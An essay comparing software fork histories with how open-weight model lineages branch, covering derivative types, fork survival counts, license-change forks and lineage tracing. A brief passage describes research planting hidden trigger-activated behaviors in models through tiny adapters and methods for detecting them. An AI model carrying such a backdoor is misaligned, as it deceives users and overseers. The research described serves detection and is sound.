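# What open-source software forks predict about the fragmentation of open-weight model lineages

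## What a software fork and a derivative model have in common

A software fork is a copy of a program's source code that someone develops separately from the original. Open-source licenses allow anyone to make one, and programmers have done so for decades. Some forks became lasting rivals of the original project, a few rejoined it, and others were abandoned. People now build on open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, in a similar way. After a company publishes a model, other people retrain it, compress it or merge it with other models, then publish the result. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a study of how to verify a model's parentage.

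Researchers have studied software forks for far longer than they have studied model families, so the history of forks may offer predictions about those families. Many of these predictions concern fragmentation, in which users, maintainers and fixes are split among versions that no longer exchange changes.

### Hard forks and social forks

The project that somebody copies is the upstream, and the copies that descend from it are downstream. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of fork. A hard fork is a copy that becomes an independent line of development, usually under a new name and often in competition with the original. Its maintainers take in the patches that upstream had refused and start the redesign they wanted (DeVault, *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning*, 2019). A social fork is a public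 copy on a site such as GitHub whose owner mainly wants to propose changes to the original. The owner edits the copy and sends a pull request, which upstream's maintainers accept or decline.

Ultimaker, for example, is a hard fork of Marlin, the control software for many 3D printers. Ultimaker's developers fixed a fault in their version, and Marlin's developers fixed the same fault upstream two years later, though the downstream fix had been public all that time. A contributor working in a social fork would have sent the fix to Marlin's maintainers as a pull request.

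In practice, the boundary between social forks and hard forks is blurry. Zhou and colleagues identified 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, interviewed 18 maintainers, and found that many of the hard forks had grown slowly out of social forks without anyone planning a split. They also cite an earlier count of the active forks of nine popular JavaScript projects, in which only 14 percent had ever contributed a change back to the original project.

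### What an open-weight release contains

A language model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. The architecture determines how the weights turn input text into output text, and training sets their values. An open-weight release contains the weights, the code to run them, a license and usually a model card. A model card is a text file that, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, should describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and test results.

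An open-weight release usually lacks the material that produced the weights. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists the raw data, the preprocessing, and the exact training algorithms and settings as missing. Some developers do publish their data and training recipes, including the research institute Ai2 for Olmo and Nvidia for Nemotron. The omission matters because nobody can reconstruct the data from the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, a Lawfare article, describe training as lossy compression and compare the resulting model to a cake, from which no one can confidently work out the ingredients and how it was baked.

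### Four ways to make a derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, applies this definition strictly and excludes models that share only another's architecture or code. By the same definition, a model that only learned from another's outputs (distillation) is not a derivative either. The model that supplied the weights is the base model, which may already have had safety training to make it refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. A base model and all its direct and indirect derivatives form a lineage.

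Hugging Face recognizes four relations between a derivative and its base: finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. W_base denotes the base model's weights, and W_child denotes the derivative's.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. It can move every weight, so

W_child = W_base + D

where D, the difference, has as many entries as the model has weights. It is the counterpart of what programmers call a diff, the list of lines that changed between two versions of a file.

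An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new parameters. In the common "low-rank" form, the D for each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, D = BA. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full D has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer. The developer can publish the adapter alone, which is useless without its base, or add D to the base weights and publish the whole model. Even very small adapters can change how a model behaves. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, to plant hidden behaviors. One of their models included basketball references in its answers only when the user's message began with a particular code.

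Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. The result is W_child = Q(W_base), where Q rounds each weight to one of a short list of permitted values. The simplest version picks a step size s, stores each weight w as the whole number nearest to w/s, and multiplies that number by s when the model runs. With s = 0.05, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 5 and comes back as 0.25. According to *OpenMarkX* (2025), a platform for watermarking model outputs, quantization usually reduces each weight from 32 or 16 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. In quantization, D is the rounding error, an unintended side effect of the lower precision.

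Rounding a model's weights can also give different results depending on the software used. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports a test in which five independent codebases quantized the same 8-billion-parameter Llama weights to the same 4-bit format and produced six outputs, no two of which matched bit for bit. Two people who quantize the same model may well get different files, whereas two programmers who copy the same repository get identical ones.

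A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training:

W_child = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

The coefficients usually add up to 1, and the parents must have the same shape. If both parents are fine-tunes of one base, the formula reduces to W_base + a₁D₁ + a₂D₂, the base plus a scaled-down sum of the two changes. The vocabulary shared with software is most misleading here. Git, the standard version-control program, halts a merge when two programmers have edited the same line, and a person has to settle the conflict. A weighted sum produces a number for every weight even if the parents' changes are incompatible, so the person merging the models has to test the child to find out whether the changes work together.

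Hugging Face's label also covers models that the formula does not. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose listed parents include an image encoder from Google and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. These two networks are too different to average, so in such cases the label must mean that the model was assembled from parts.

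Developers chain these operations. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that models often alternate between fine-tuning and merging, and compares this pattern to branching and merging in code. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly expanded a 4-bit model, added an adapter's D to it and quantized the result again, introducing roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent relative error in each round.

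### Where the two correspond

| | Software fork | Derivative model | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nearly free, open to anyone | Nearly free, open to anyone | Close |
| Naming | Hard forks usually take a new name; GitHub records the parent of copies made there | The publisher picks a name and may or may not declare a parent | Partial |
| License | Standard open-source terms | Open-source terms, or a company's own with limits on users and uses | Partial |
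| Dependence on an upstream | Can end once the fork has its own developers | Persists, since most of the model's abilities come from the original training | At the start only |
| Material for deep changes | The full source code | Training data, often missing | Poor |
| A new generation | Mostly programmers' time | A new base, at very high cost | Poor |
| Reading a change | Line by line | No general method | Poor |

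Model parentage is poorly documented. *modelDNA* cites a measurement that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. *Towards Imputation* reports that 86 of the 155 patterns of descent it recovered were missing from publishers' declarations. Software also has undeclared copies, but weight files lack the history that a Git repository ordinarily includes.

Some open-weight licenses are closer to open-source licenses than others. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 let holders redistribute the model and works derived from it, as an open-source license would, but they prohibit certain uses and exclude any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Nobel and colleagues think redrafting the license would easily fix most of these departures. They consider the missing training data a more serious problem, because the Open Source Definition,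 the software industry's standard, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For example, they argue that no engineer outside Meta could have built Llama 3, a large improvement on Llama 2, from Llama 2's weights. Apple, by contrast, could build its Darwin operating system on existing open-source code because it had the source.

The last row of the table needs a qualification. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, and the result can settle questions of ancestry. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was briefly regarded as a breakthrough fine-tune, until members of the public compared its weights with those of other models and discredited the claims. But the subtraction doesn't show what the changes do. A programmer reading a pull request can usually work that out by comparing the old lines with the new ones, whereas the D of a fine-tune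 is a list of billions of mostly small numbers.

Researchers have made partial progress in identifying what fine-tuning changed in a model. Goel and colleagues trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own change. They produced 4,760 models, each with a hidden topic behind a trigger phrase, then trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. On a five-point scale for how close the stated topic came to the true one, their method averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for asking the model twenty ordinary questions. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news a model had learned, and vice versa. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the base and fine-tuned models assign to each possible next word-piece, and ranks the word-pieces whose scores changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces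 in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a network's intermediate values.

These tools also err in the other direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that fine-tuning can rotate the way a network represents a concept it already had, and that one leading family of methods cannot distinguish this from a newly learned concept. Researchers can sometimes recover the theme of a narrow change, so it is slightly too strong to say that nobody can read weights. But they cannot yet certify that a change contains nothing else, which a code reviewer at least tries to do.

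### The argument over Linux

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Llama models by comparing them to Linux, the open-source operating system that now runs most web servers. Linux started behind the closed Unix systems and replaced many of them. He argued that open models would do the same to closed ones, and would be safer because more people could examine them. Meta has since shipped its first closed model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Companies still draw the comparison, however. In July 2026 a group of them published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and had more than 270 signatories by August 3. Nvidia's Jensen Huang drew the same parallel, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories concede that after release,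 modified versions of models "are difficult to trace or reverse," a difference from software that bears directly on forks.

In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Ramakrishnan (2026) grants that open weights attract no Linux-style contributions but argues that they give buyers a credible right to leave. His example is a US export order that came three days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went online. Anthropic could not comply selectively and had to shut off access, so every business built on the model lost it without warning. A company that holds its own copy of the weights does not face that particular risk. The comparison with software seems sound to me here, since the right to keep and run a copy was always half of what an open-source license granted.

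Nobel and colleagues accept part of Zuckerberg's case: outsiders can probe an open-weight model for flaws, publish what they find and adapt the model cheaply. They reject the rest because pull requests and forks, the two practices that made open-source development work, both fail without training data. They argue that contributors cannot predict what a proposed change will do, and that the developers of a fine-tuned model never gain control over its core development. The claim about prediction is slightly overstated, since anyone can test a model before and after a change, although tests only sample its behavior, while a code review can cover every line. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) later add in *Unbundling AI Openness* that companies open their models for strategic reasons. This distinguishes open models from open-source software less than it seems to, because by their own account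 company employees now make more than half of all open-source contributions.

The critics' best argument is that open models lack open-source software's cycle of contribution. A Linux user who fixes a bug does the work once, and every other user benefits. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, finds that users of open models don't feed improvements back into them in this way, so the developer bears almost all the cost. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, attributes this to the kind of cost involved. Engineers can donate their labor, but somebody has to buy the hardware and energy that training also requires. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, made a related point in a 2025 interview reported by The Decoder. He said that people can see the weights without understanding what happens inside the model, and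 that combining many people's contributions doesn't bring the benefits it does in software.

Defenders can answer that the critics overlook a cycle that runs from one model generation to the next. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* compares Linux to a complete training recipe such as Olmo's, and treats a set of weights as more like one installed version. Outsiders can improve the data or the training code, and the next model benefits. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers from 14 open model projects and found this sort of collaboration on datasets, benchmarks and software tools. They also cite research in which users crowd around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. So the cycle does exist across generations, but mostly around projects that publish more than weights.

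If the critics are right that changes to weights cannot flow back upstream, open-weight models are less likely to see the benefits that Linux did, and their lineages are more likely to divide. A derivative is like a social fork in that people make it casually and it depends heavily on its upstream, but its changes seldom return there, as with a hard fork.

### How to judge a prediction

Similar vocabulary is weak evidence, so a prediction from forks to models has to pass four checks.

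1. The fork record shows a regularity across many projects. Famous cases mislead: one early writer supposed that a fork and its original rarely both survive, and a later count of 220 forked projects found joint survival to be the most common outcome.
2. There is a mechanism behind the regularity, a reason in what developers can do and what it costs them.
3. The same mechanism exists for models.
4. Measurements of actual models show the predicted pattern.

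Marlin's late repair can serve as a test case for these checks. The first check requires counts of delayed fixes, because one case does not establish a pattern. The likely mechanism is that the two teams stopped following each other's work, so each had to find and write the repair alone. Models also have separate teams, with the added obstacle that a developer who notices a repair in a related model cannot pick out the relevant lines and copy them. The fourth check, still to be done, is whether flaws persist in derivatives after someone has repaired the base model.

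A prediction holds if it passes all four checks. If the models show the pattern but lack the mechanism, something other than forking dynamics produced the pattern, and the match does not support using software forks to predict it. If the mechanism is present but nobody has measured the models, the prediction is still untested.

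## How software forks end

David Wheeler, a software security specialist, listed four ways a hard fork can end: the fork stops, the fork and the original merge again, the original stops, or both continue, usually with different users. He expected the first to be the most common, because declaring a fork is easy and keeping one going takes a lot of work. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, added a fifth ending, in which both projects stop.

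### Five well-known forks

The BSD operating systems are the standard example of a split in which both sides continued. OpenBSD began in October 1995, when personal and philosophical differences divided the developers of NetBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix. *Working dataset for paper* (Robles, 2012), the research notes behind the study of forks, lists both systems as still in development. NetBSD and a third system, FreeBSD, grew out of 386BSD, a project that no longer exists. Developers of the three systems have talked about merging to avoid doing the same work three times, but the systems have stayed separate because each has its own specialty: stability on Intel processors for FreeBSD, support for as many kinds of hardware as possible for NetBSD, and security for OpenBSD.

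Linux libc was a fork that lost to its original, the GNU project's C library. A C library is a collection of basic functions that almost every program on a Unix-like system uses. In 1994 the Linux developers thought the GNU project was improving its library, now called glibc, too slowly, so they copied it and developed their own version. The GNU version then overtook the fork in standards support, features and speed, and in 1997 and 1998 nearly all Linux systems went back to it. The GNU project could not use much of the work on the fork, because it keeps strict copyright records and nobody could establish who had written the changes.

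A fork replaced XFree86, the software that drew windows on the screen in most free Unix-like systems. In February 2004, XFree86's leaders added a clause about credit to its license. The Free Software Foundation judged the new terms incompatible with the GPL, the license used by much Linux software, and most Linux distributions refused the new version. In April, the X.Org Foundation released a fork based on the code from before the license change. Most of XFree86's developers, who already had other complaints about the project, moved to the fork. The last recorded change to XFree86's code was in February 2009.

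A fork of GCC, the GNU project's compiler, became the official version. Cygnus, a company whose programmers were among GCC's most active developers, grew frustrated with how slowly the official maintainer accepted changes. In 1997 it started a fork called EGCS and invited others to join. The EGCS developers accepted patches faster, and their compiler soon surpassed the original, though they never presented it as the new official GCC. In April 1999 the Free Software Foundation adopted the EGCS code as GCC and handed the project to the EGCS developers. Wheeler counts this as a merger, although one side's code replaced the other's.

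Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, reunited with its fork on more equal terms. Early in 2015 some of its developers started the fork, called io.js, after a public dispute with Joyent, the company that managed the project, according to The Next Web's *Node.js and io.js are settling their differences, merging back together* (2015). InfoQ (2015) reported that the io.js developers released a new version every week and won support from Uber, MongoDB and Microsoft's cloud service. In February Joyent announced a plan to give Node.js to a neutral foundation, and Joyent's chief executive invited the io.js technical committee to a private meeting. By June the two groups had agreed to merge their code and technical committees, according to the Linux Foundation's *Node.js Foundation Advances Community Collaboration, Announces New Members and Ratified Technical Governance* (2015).

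Both sides' working methods survived the merger. In Free Software Magazine's *Interview with Mikeal Rogers*, the io.js organizer explained that the io.js rules became the basis for Node's regular releases, while Joyent's caution carried over into long-term support for older versions. The reunion was probably easier than most because the dispute was mainly about who ran the project, which a foundation could settle, and because the two versions had only a few months to grow apart.

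### Two counts of fork endings

People remember these forks because they were unusual, so the forks don't show how common each ending is. Robles and González-Barahona made the first broad count. They searched the English Wikipedia for software forks, read about 1,500 pages, and found 220 forks that met their definition. A fork had to have a new name, a copy of the original's code, its own website and tools, and a separate community of developers. They then checked whether each original and its fork were still active.

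For their GitHub study, Zhou and colleagues used a program instead. It searched 47 million forks for signs of independent development, such as 100 commits of the fork's own, more than a year of activity, or at least three pull requests from outsiders. It then removed likely false positives, including any fork with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. This left the 15,306 hard forks, about one in every 3,000 forks on the site. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes.

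Of those hard forks, 1,052 were attempts to revive inactive projects. The other 14,254 were copies of active projects, so they are the better comparison with Wheeler's list.

| Ending | Robles and González-Barahona: 218 forks | Zhou and colleagues: 14,254 hard forks of active projects |
|---|---|---|
| Both continued | 95 (43.6%) | 723 (5.1%) |
| Original ended, fork lasted longer | 65 (29.8%) | 7,280 (51.1%) |
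| Fork ended, original lasted longer | 30 (13.8%) | 6,251 (43.9%) |
| Both ended | 19 (8.7%) | No separate count |
| Re-merged | 7 (3.2%) | No separate count |
| Other | 2 (0.9%) | No separate count |

The outcome table in the Wikipedia study covers 218 of the 220 forks. It shows that 13.8 percent of the forks ended, compared with 29.8 percent of the originals, which contradicts Wheeler's guess that the fork is usually the side that fails. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly swap these two percentages when they cite the table.

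However, in 44 of the 65 cases behind the 29.8 percent figure, developers started the fork because the original had stopped or seemed about to stop. The Apache web server, for example, took over from an abandoned server written at NCSA, an American supercomputing center. Only 21 originals, including XFree86, ended after a fork that began for some other reason. When the 44 rescues are left out, the fork ended somewhat more often than the original, in 30 cases compared with 21. Robles and González-Barahona consider this difference too small to support Wheeler's guess. They suggest that developers know how hard it is to compete with an established project, and only fork when they think they have a good chance.

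Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the two sides exchanged any code after the split, and found no exchange in 11,777 of the 14,254 cases, or 83 percent. (Their text says 16.18 percent of pairs were in contact, which is a share of all 15,306 hard forks. Among forks of active projects, the share is 17.4 percent.) Even among the 723 pairs in which both sides stayed active, 562 exchanged nothing. Their categories add up to 1,889 cases in which the fork took in changes from the original and 922 in which the original took in changes from the fork, with 334 pairs counted in both totals.

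The true amount of contact is probably a little higher. The program relied on Git's merge history, so it could miss a fix that somebody had copied by hand. It also excluded forks that had sent 30 percent or more of their commits back to the original, as probable social forks. That rule is reasonable for finding independent projects, but it removes some of the pairs that cooperated most. Neither problem seems large enough to bring the 83 percent figure below half.

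The interviews help explain why there was so little contact. Four maintainers of hard forks hoped to merge with the original eventually, but none had a concrete plan. Three others were interested in the original's changes but didn't monitor them and hadn't brought any in for a long time. One of them said the two versions had become too different for anything but minor improvements to carry over. Others found that GitHub's tools for following related projects were hard to use and didn't scale to many forks. One maintainer, however, still depended on the original for improvements, even though his fork was more than 1,500 commits ahead of it. He said its changes were much easier to merge because its developers carefully controlled what went into their project.

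### Why the counts differ so much

Both sides continued in 44 percent of the forks on Wikipedia but in only 5 percent of those on GitHub. Much of this gap is due to fame, since a fork that collapses after a few weeks seldom gets a mention in an encyclopedia. The effect is clear among rescue forks. The Wikipedia study classified 44 forks as responses to the end of the original project, and all 44 had outlasted it. On GitHub, 420 of the 1,052 attempts to revive an inactive project lasted no more than two quarters. Rescues presumably failed before GitHub too, but few people wrote about them.

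The originals of famous forks are also more likely to survive, because they usually have many users and developers. Most projects on GitHub are small, and small projects often stop for reasons unrelated to forks. Suppose that one small project in five is still active after several years. If the survival of a project and its fork were independent, both would still be active in only 4 percent of pairs, even if they never competed for users. The 5 percent in the GitHub study is therefore weak evidence that forks cause their originals to stop, and may mostly reflect how short-lived small projects are.

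The studies also defined forks differently. Every fork in the Wikipedia sample had a new name and a separate community, so nearly all of them must have been deliberate splits. Only about 36 percent of the hard forks on GitHub had changed their name. Many of them were unplanned, often because the original project's maintainers had rejected a change or hadn't replied. People who never planned to run a separate project have less reason to keep it going.

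The studies used different cut-off dates. Robles and González-Barahona did most of their checking in August 2011 and counted a project as ended only if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, so a single commit in the year before the check was enough to count as alive. Most of their forks were also fairly young, since developers had started around 20 a year from 2003 onward and only 13 in total before 1998. Zhou and colleagues used data up to mid-2019 and warn that older forks have had more time to end. Neither study followed a group of forks from their start for a fixed number of years, as a proper survival rate would require.

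The Wikipedia figures are the closer match for a rivalry between two well-known models with full-time developers. The GitHub figures better fit the typical derivative on Hugging Face, which somebody made casually and few people have heard of. Even the GitHub figures are probably too optimistic for such derivatives, because they include only forks that showed signs of independent development and had at least three stars.

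### Forks that followed a license change

Neither study recorded whether the original's developers moved to the fork, and Robles and González-Barahona left that question for later research. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) partly answers it for three recent splits. Foster is the director of data science at CHAOSS, which measures the health of open-source communities.

All three splits began the same way. A company owned a popular open-source project, and larger cloud providers were earning money by selling it as a service. Under pressure from investors, the company replaced the open-source license with one that restricted competitors. Users or contributors then copied the last version under the old license and kept developing it. Such forks are uncommon even after a license change. Foster counted about 18 projects whose owners had dropped open-source licenses since 2018, and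 found only five forks that lasted, including the three in the study. Foster (2026) notes in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that the database company MongoDB started this wave of license changes in 2018 and that no fork resulted.

Foster's two sets of figures show how different the three cases were. A regular contributor here is someone who made at least 10 commits in the period to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least 5 to one of the other projects.

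| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Searching and analyzing large collections of data | Setting up cloud servers and networks | Storing data in memory for fast access |
| License change | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Commits to the original by regular outside contributors, year before | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Founders of the fork | Amazon | Companies that used Terraform, under the Linux Foundation | Redis contributors, under the Linux Foundation |
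| Regular contributors to the fork, first year | 7 at Amazon, 2 elsewhere | 31 at 11 organizations | 52 at 13 companies |
| People who had also contributed to the original | 9, counting occasional contributors | None | 22 |

The license changes had little effect on who developed Elasticsearch and Terraform. Employees of their owners, Elastic and HashiCorp, wrote at least 90 percent of the added lines both before and after, so the projects had hardly any outside contributors to lose. Redis had 12 regular contributors from other companies, including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, in the year before its license change, and none in the six months after. Most of them went to Valkey, which launched eight days after the change. Valkey's developers therefore knew the code from the start, while the developers of OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had to learn it.

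The forks under a neutral foundation attracted a wider range of contributors than the one under Amazon. In OpenSearch's first year, the seven Amazon employees wrote 80 percent of the added lines. Companies may be reluctant to assign their engineers to a project that a competitor controls, and under the Linux Foundation no single company owns the project. But three cases are too few to isolate the effect of a foundation, because the forks also differed in other ways. Amazon's share of the lines added to OpenSearch had already fallen to 63 percent in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. A foundation also doesn't guarantee an even spread of work. Spacelift employees wrote 55 percent of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year.

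All three forks have continued, although the evidence is uneven. OpenSearch's downloads rose 78 percent in its first year under the foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary with Community Growth, Agentic AI* (2025). In July 2026, the project announced that it had passed 2 billion downloads and had more than 400 contributing organizations (OpenSearch, 2026). These are the project's own promotional figures, and download counts include automated downloads and repeat installations, but they make it unlikely that the project is fading.

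OpenTofu has the least data, and Foster's count of its contributors stops in September 2024. According to the 2026 presentation, people use both the originals and the forks, but the originals have lost some users, and more where the fork belongs to a foundation, as OpenTofu and Valkey do. Foster estimated usage from GitHub stars and forks, which is a rough measure because starring a project takes little effort and most companies never star the software they run.

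Valkey has the best evidence of lasting development. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey's developers made slightly more commits than Redis's in all but two months of 2025. Valkey also had more active contributors, though usually by fewer than ten. RedMonk, an analyst firm, observes that most forks decline soon after they start and that Valkey has not. It discloses that its clients include Amazon, Google and Percona, whose employees contribute to Valkey. Percona's analysis, *Community Erosion Post License Change*, found that Valkey averaged 80 pull requests a month in 2025, compared with 42 for Redis. These figures don't measure how many people use each database, a limit that RedMonk acknowledges for commit data in general.

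Redis has recovered too. Its original author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, returned and became one of its main contributors again. In May 2025 the company added the AGPL, an open-source license, as an option. Elastic had done the same for Elasticsearch in August 2024. Both companies reversed much of the decision that caused the split, yet neither fork rejoined its original.

Part of the reason is legal. Valkey still uses Redis's original BSD license, which lets anyone reuse the code on almost any terms. The AGPL requires people who distribute a modified version, or offer it as an online service, to publish their changes under the same license. Redis's developers can therefore take code from Valkey, but Valkey's developers can't take Redis's new code without giving up their own license, as Techzine explains. The forks also had their own contributors, release schedules and corporate backers by the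 time the licenses changed again. Joyent made its offer to the io.js developers within weeks, before any of that had built up.

### What the fork record predicts

The counts and case histories support four predictions. The predictions differ in how well they meet the first two tests, which require a regularity across many projects and a mechanism that explains it.

1. Most forks fade. This is true of forks in general, since the vast majority of the 47 million on GitHub show no activity at all after the copy. The mechanism is that copying is nearly free and maintenance is not. But the prediction doesn't hold for hard forks as a group, which outlasted an active original slightly more often than not. For models, it implies that most derivatives will never receive an update, and that the few with real users may well outlast their base model's support.

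2. Few pairs stay in contact. This has the strongest statistical support of the four, because 83 percent of the hard forks of active projects exchanged no code with the original. Every change on one side makes it harder to bring in changes from the other, and somebody has to spend time keeping watch. When code does cross over, it goes from the original to the fork about twice as often as it comes back. One likely consequence is a delay in passing on fixes.

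3. Reunion is rare. Only 7 of the 218 well-known forks merged with their original, and when it happens one side usually abandons its code. The split tends to outlast the grievance that caused it, as Redis and Elasticsearch show. Tests of this prediction on models need some care, because anyone can average the weights of two rival models without the rival developers ever speaking to each other. The equivalent of the Node.js reunion would be two teams agreeing to develop one model together.

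4. A fork lasts when experienced maintainers move to it. EGCS, X.Org and Valkey all fit, and so do earlier successes that Foster mentions, such as LibreOffice, which people involved in OpenOffice started. The mechanism is plausible, since these people already know the code and can repair it. But nobody has counted how often forks with and without such people survive, so this prediction rests on cases that someone chose because they were famous. OpenTofu is also a counterexample, having started with no Terraform contributors, and OpenSearch had only a few from Elasticsearch. A more accurate version is that a fork lasts when experienced maintainers join it or when companies that depend on the software pay other engineers to learn it. For a model, that would mean recruiting people from the original training team, or finding a company willing to pay for new training runs.

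## How open-weight lineages branch and compete

To test the fork predictions on models, researchers need a record of which model came from which. They have to reconstruct it from labels that publishers fill in themselves, or from the weights.

### Family trees from publishers' labels

Every model on Hugging Face has a short, structured metadata file that can list its license, languages, task and other properties. One kind of tag names the base model and the type of change, such as "finetune" or "quantized." Using these tags to link each model to its parents produces family trees, or a more tangled network where merged models have several parents.

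Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to map 1.86 million models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* did the same for 2,556,240 records from February 3, 2026, but checked more sources for each model's parent. Its program read the base-model tag first. If the tag was missing, it checked the settings file that accompanies many adapters, then the base-model fields of the model card. It discarded empty entries, models listed as their own parent, and links of an unclear type.

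The resulting network had 685,139 models and 682,785 links. The other 73 percent of the records had no usable link to any other model. The network included 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. The study also lists 61,386 base models, but the five categories add up to about 29,300 more than the total, which implies that about that many base models are also counted as derivatives. This almost exactly matches the 29,286 models that the study found to have both a parent and a child, so only about 4.5 percent of derivatives have a recorded derivative of their own.

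Some of the unlinked models are original, but others are derivatives whose publishers never named a parent. A derivative with no named parent looks like a new base, which lowers the count for its real family and splits one lineage in two. Imprecise labels cause errors too. If someone retrains another person's fine-tune of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and names only Qwen as the base, the tree shows the new model as a direct child of Qwen instead of a child of the fine-tune. Recorded trees therefore probably have fewer generations than the real ones.

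False labels can make a model family look larger than it is. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) attribute a June 2024 spike in their data on derivative models mostly to spam. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider more deliberate deception, where someone might claim credit for a successful model by presenting its grandparent as its parent, or hide a stolen model's origin by retraining it several times.

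The largest connected group in the February 2026 network has 299,490 models, 44 percent of the total, and includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. These three have different architectures, so at least some of the links that join them must be mistakes or run through models assembled from parts, like Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B.

### Recovering descent from the weights

Researchers can check the labels against the models' weights. Subtracting one model's weights from another's can show that the two are related, but not which came first, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) get around this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

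Suppose that A and B are parent and child in an unknown order, and W is the witness. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract A's weights from B's and from W's. The results, B − A and W − A, are the directions in which the other two models lie when seen from A.
2. For each weight matrix, compute the cosine of the angle between the two directions: overlap(A) = (B − A)·(W − A) / (|B − A| |W − A|). A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.
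3. Average the overlaps across the model, leaving out the layers that convert text into numbers and back.
4. Do the same from B, using the directions to A and W.
5. Pick the model with the lower overlap as the parent.

A toy model with only two weights shows why this works. The parent is at (0, 0), and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the fine-tunes lie at right angles, so the overlap is 0. Seen from the fine-tune at (1, 0), the parent is in direction (−1, 0) and the sibling in direction (−1, 1). Both directions lead back toward the parent, and the overlap is 0.71. Real models have billions of weights, and separate fine-tunes tend to change them in almost unrelated directions. In the language models tested, the average overlap was 0.02 when measured from a parent and 0.55 when measured from a child.

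Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. It picked the right parent 95.3 percent of the time with one witness, and 99.4 percent when they averaged over every available witness. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did little harm. The method has most trouble with lightly trained children. The parent has the lower overlap only when

ρ < λ/2

where ρ is the overlap between the child's change and the witness's, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. If the child moved only a tenth as far as the witness, their changes must overlap by less than 0.05.

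The method requires another test to identify the family first, and it needs at least one extra model from that family. It is weaker at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. It can identify a merged model as a descendant of the base its parents share, but it can't identify those parents. Li and colleagues haven't validated it against deliberate tampering. The correct answers used to evaluate the method came from publishers' labels and descriptions, so its accuracy is less certain on unlabeled models, where people need it most. The large counts of model families still rely on labels.

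### The shape of a model family

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly typical small family in Laufer and colleagues' data. It contains the base model and 146 derivatives, 18 of which are direct children (5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies). Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but through them the family reaches five generations.

Laufer and colleagues also measured "structural virality," the average number of steps between two members of a family. In a family of one base and 100 direct derivatives, the average is just under 2. If the same 101 models formed a single chain, each made from the one before, the average would be 34. Many families have low values, so most of their members come straight from a popular base or from a model close to it. But a few chains are nearly 40 generations long.

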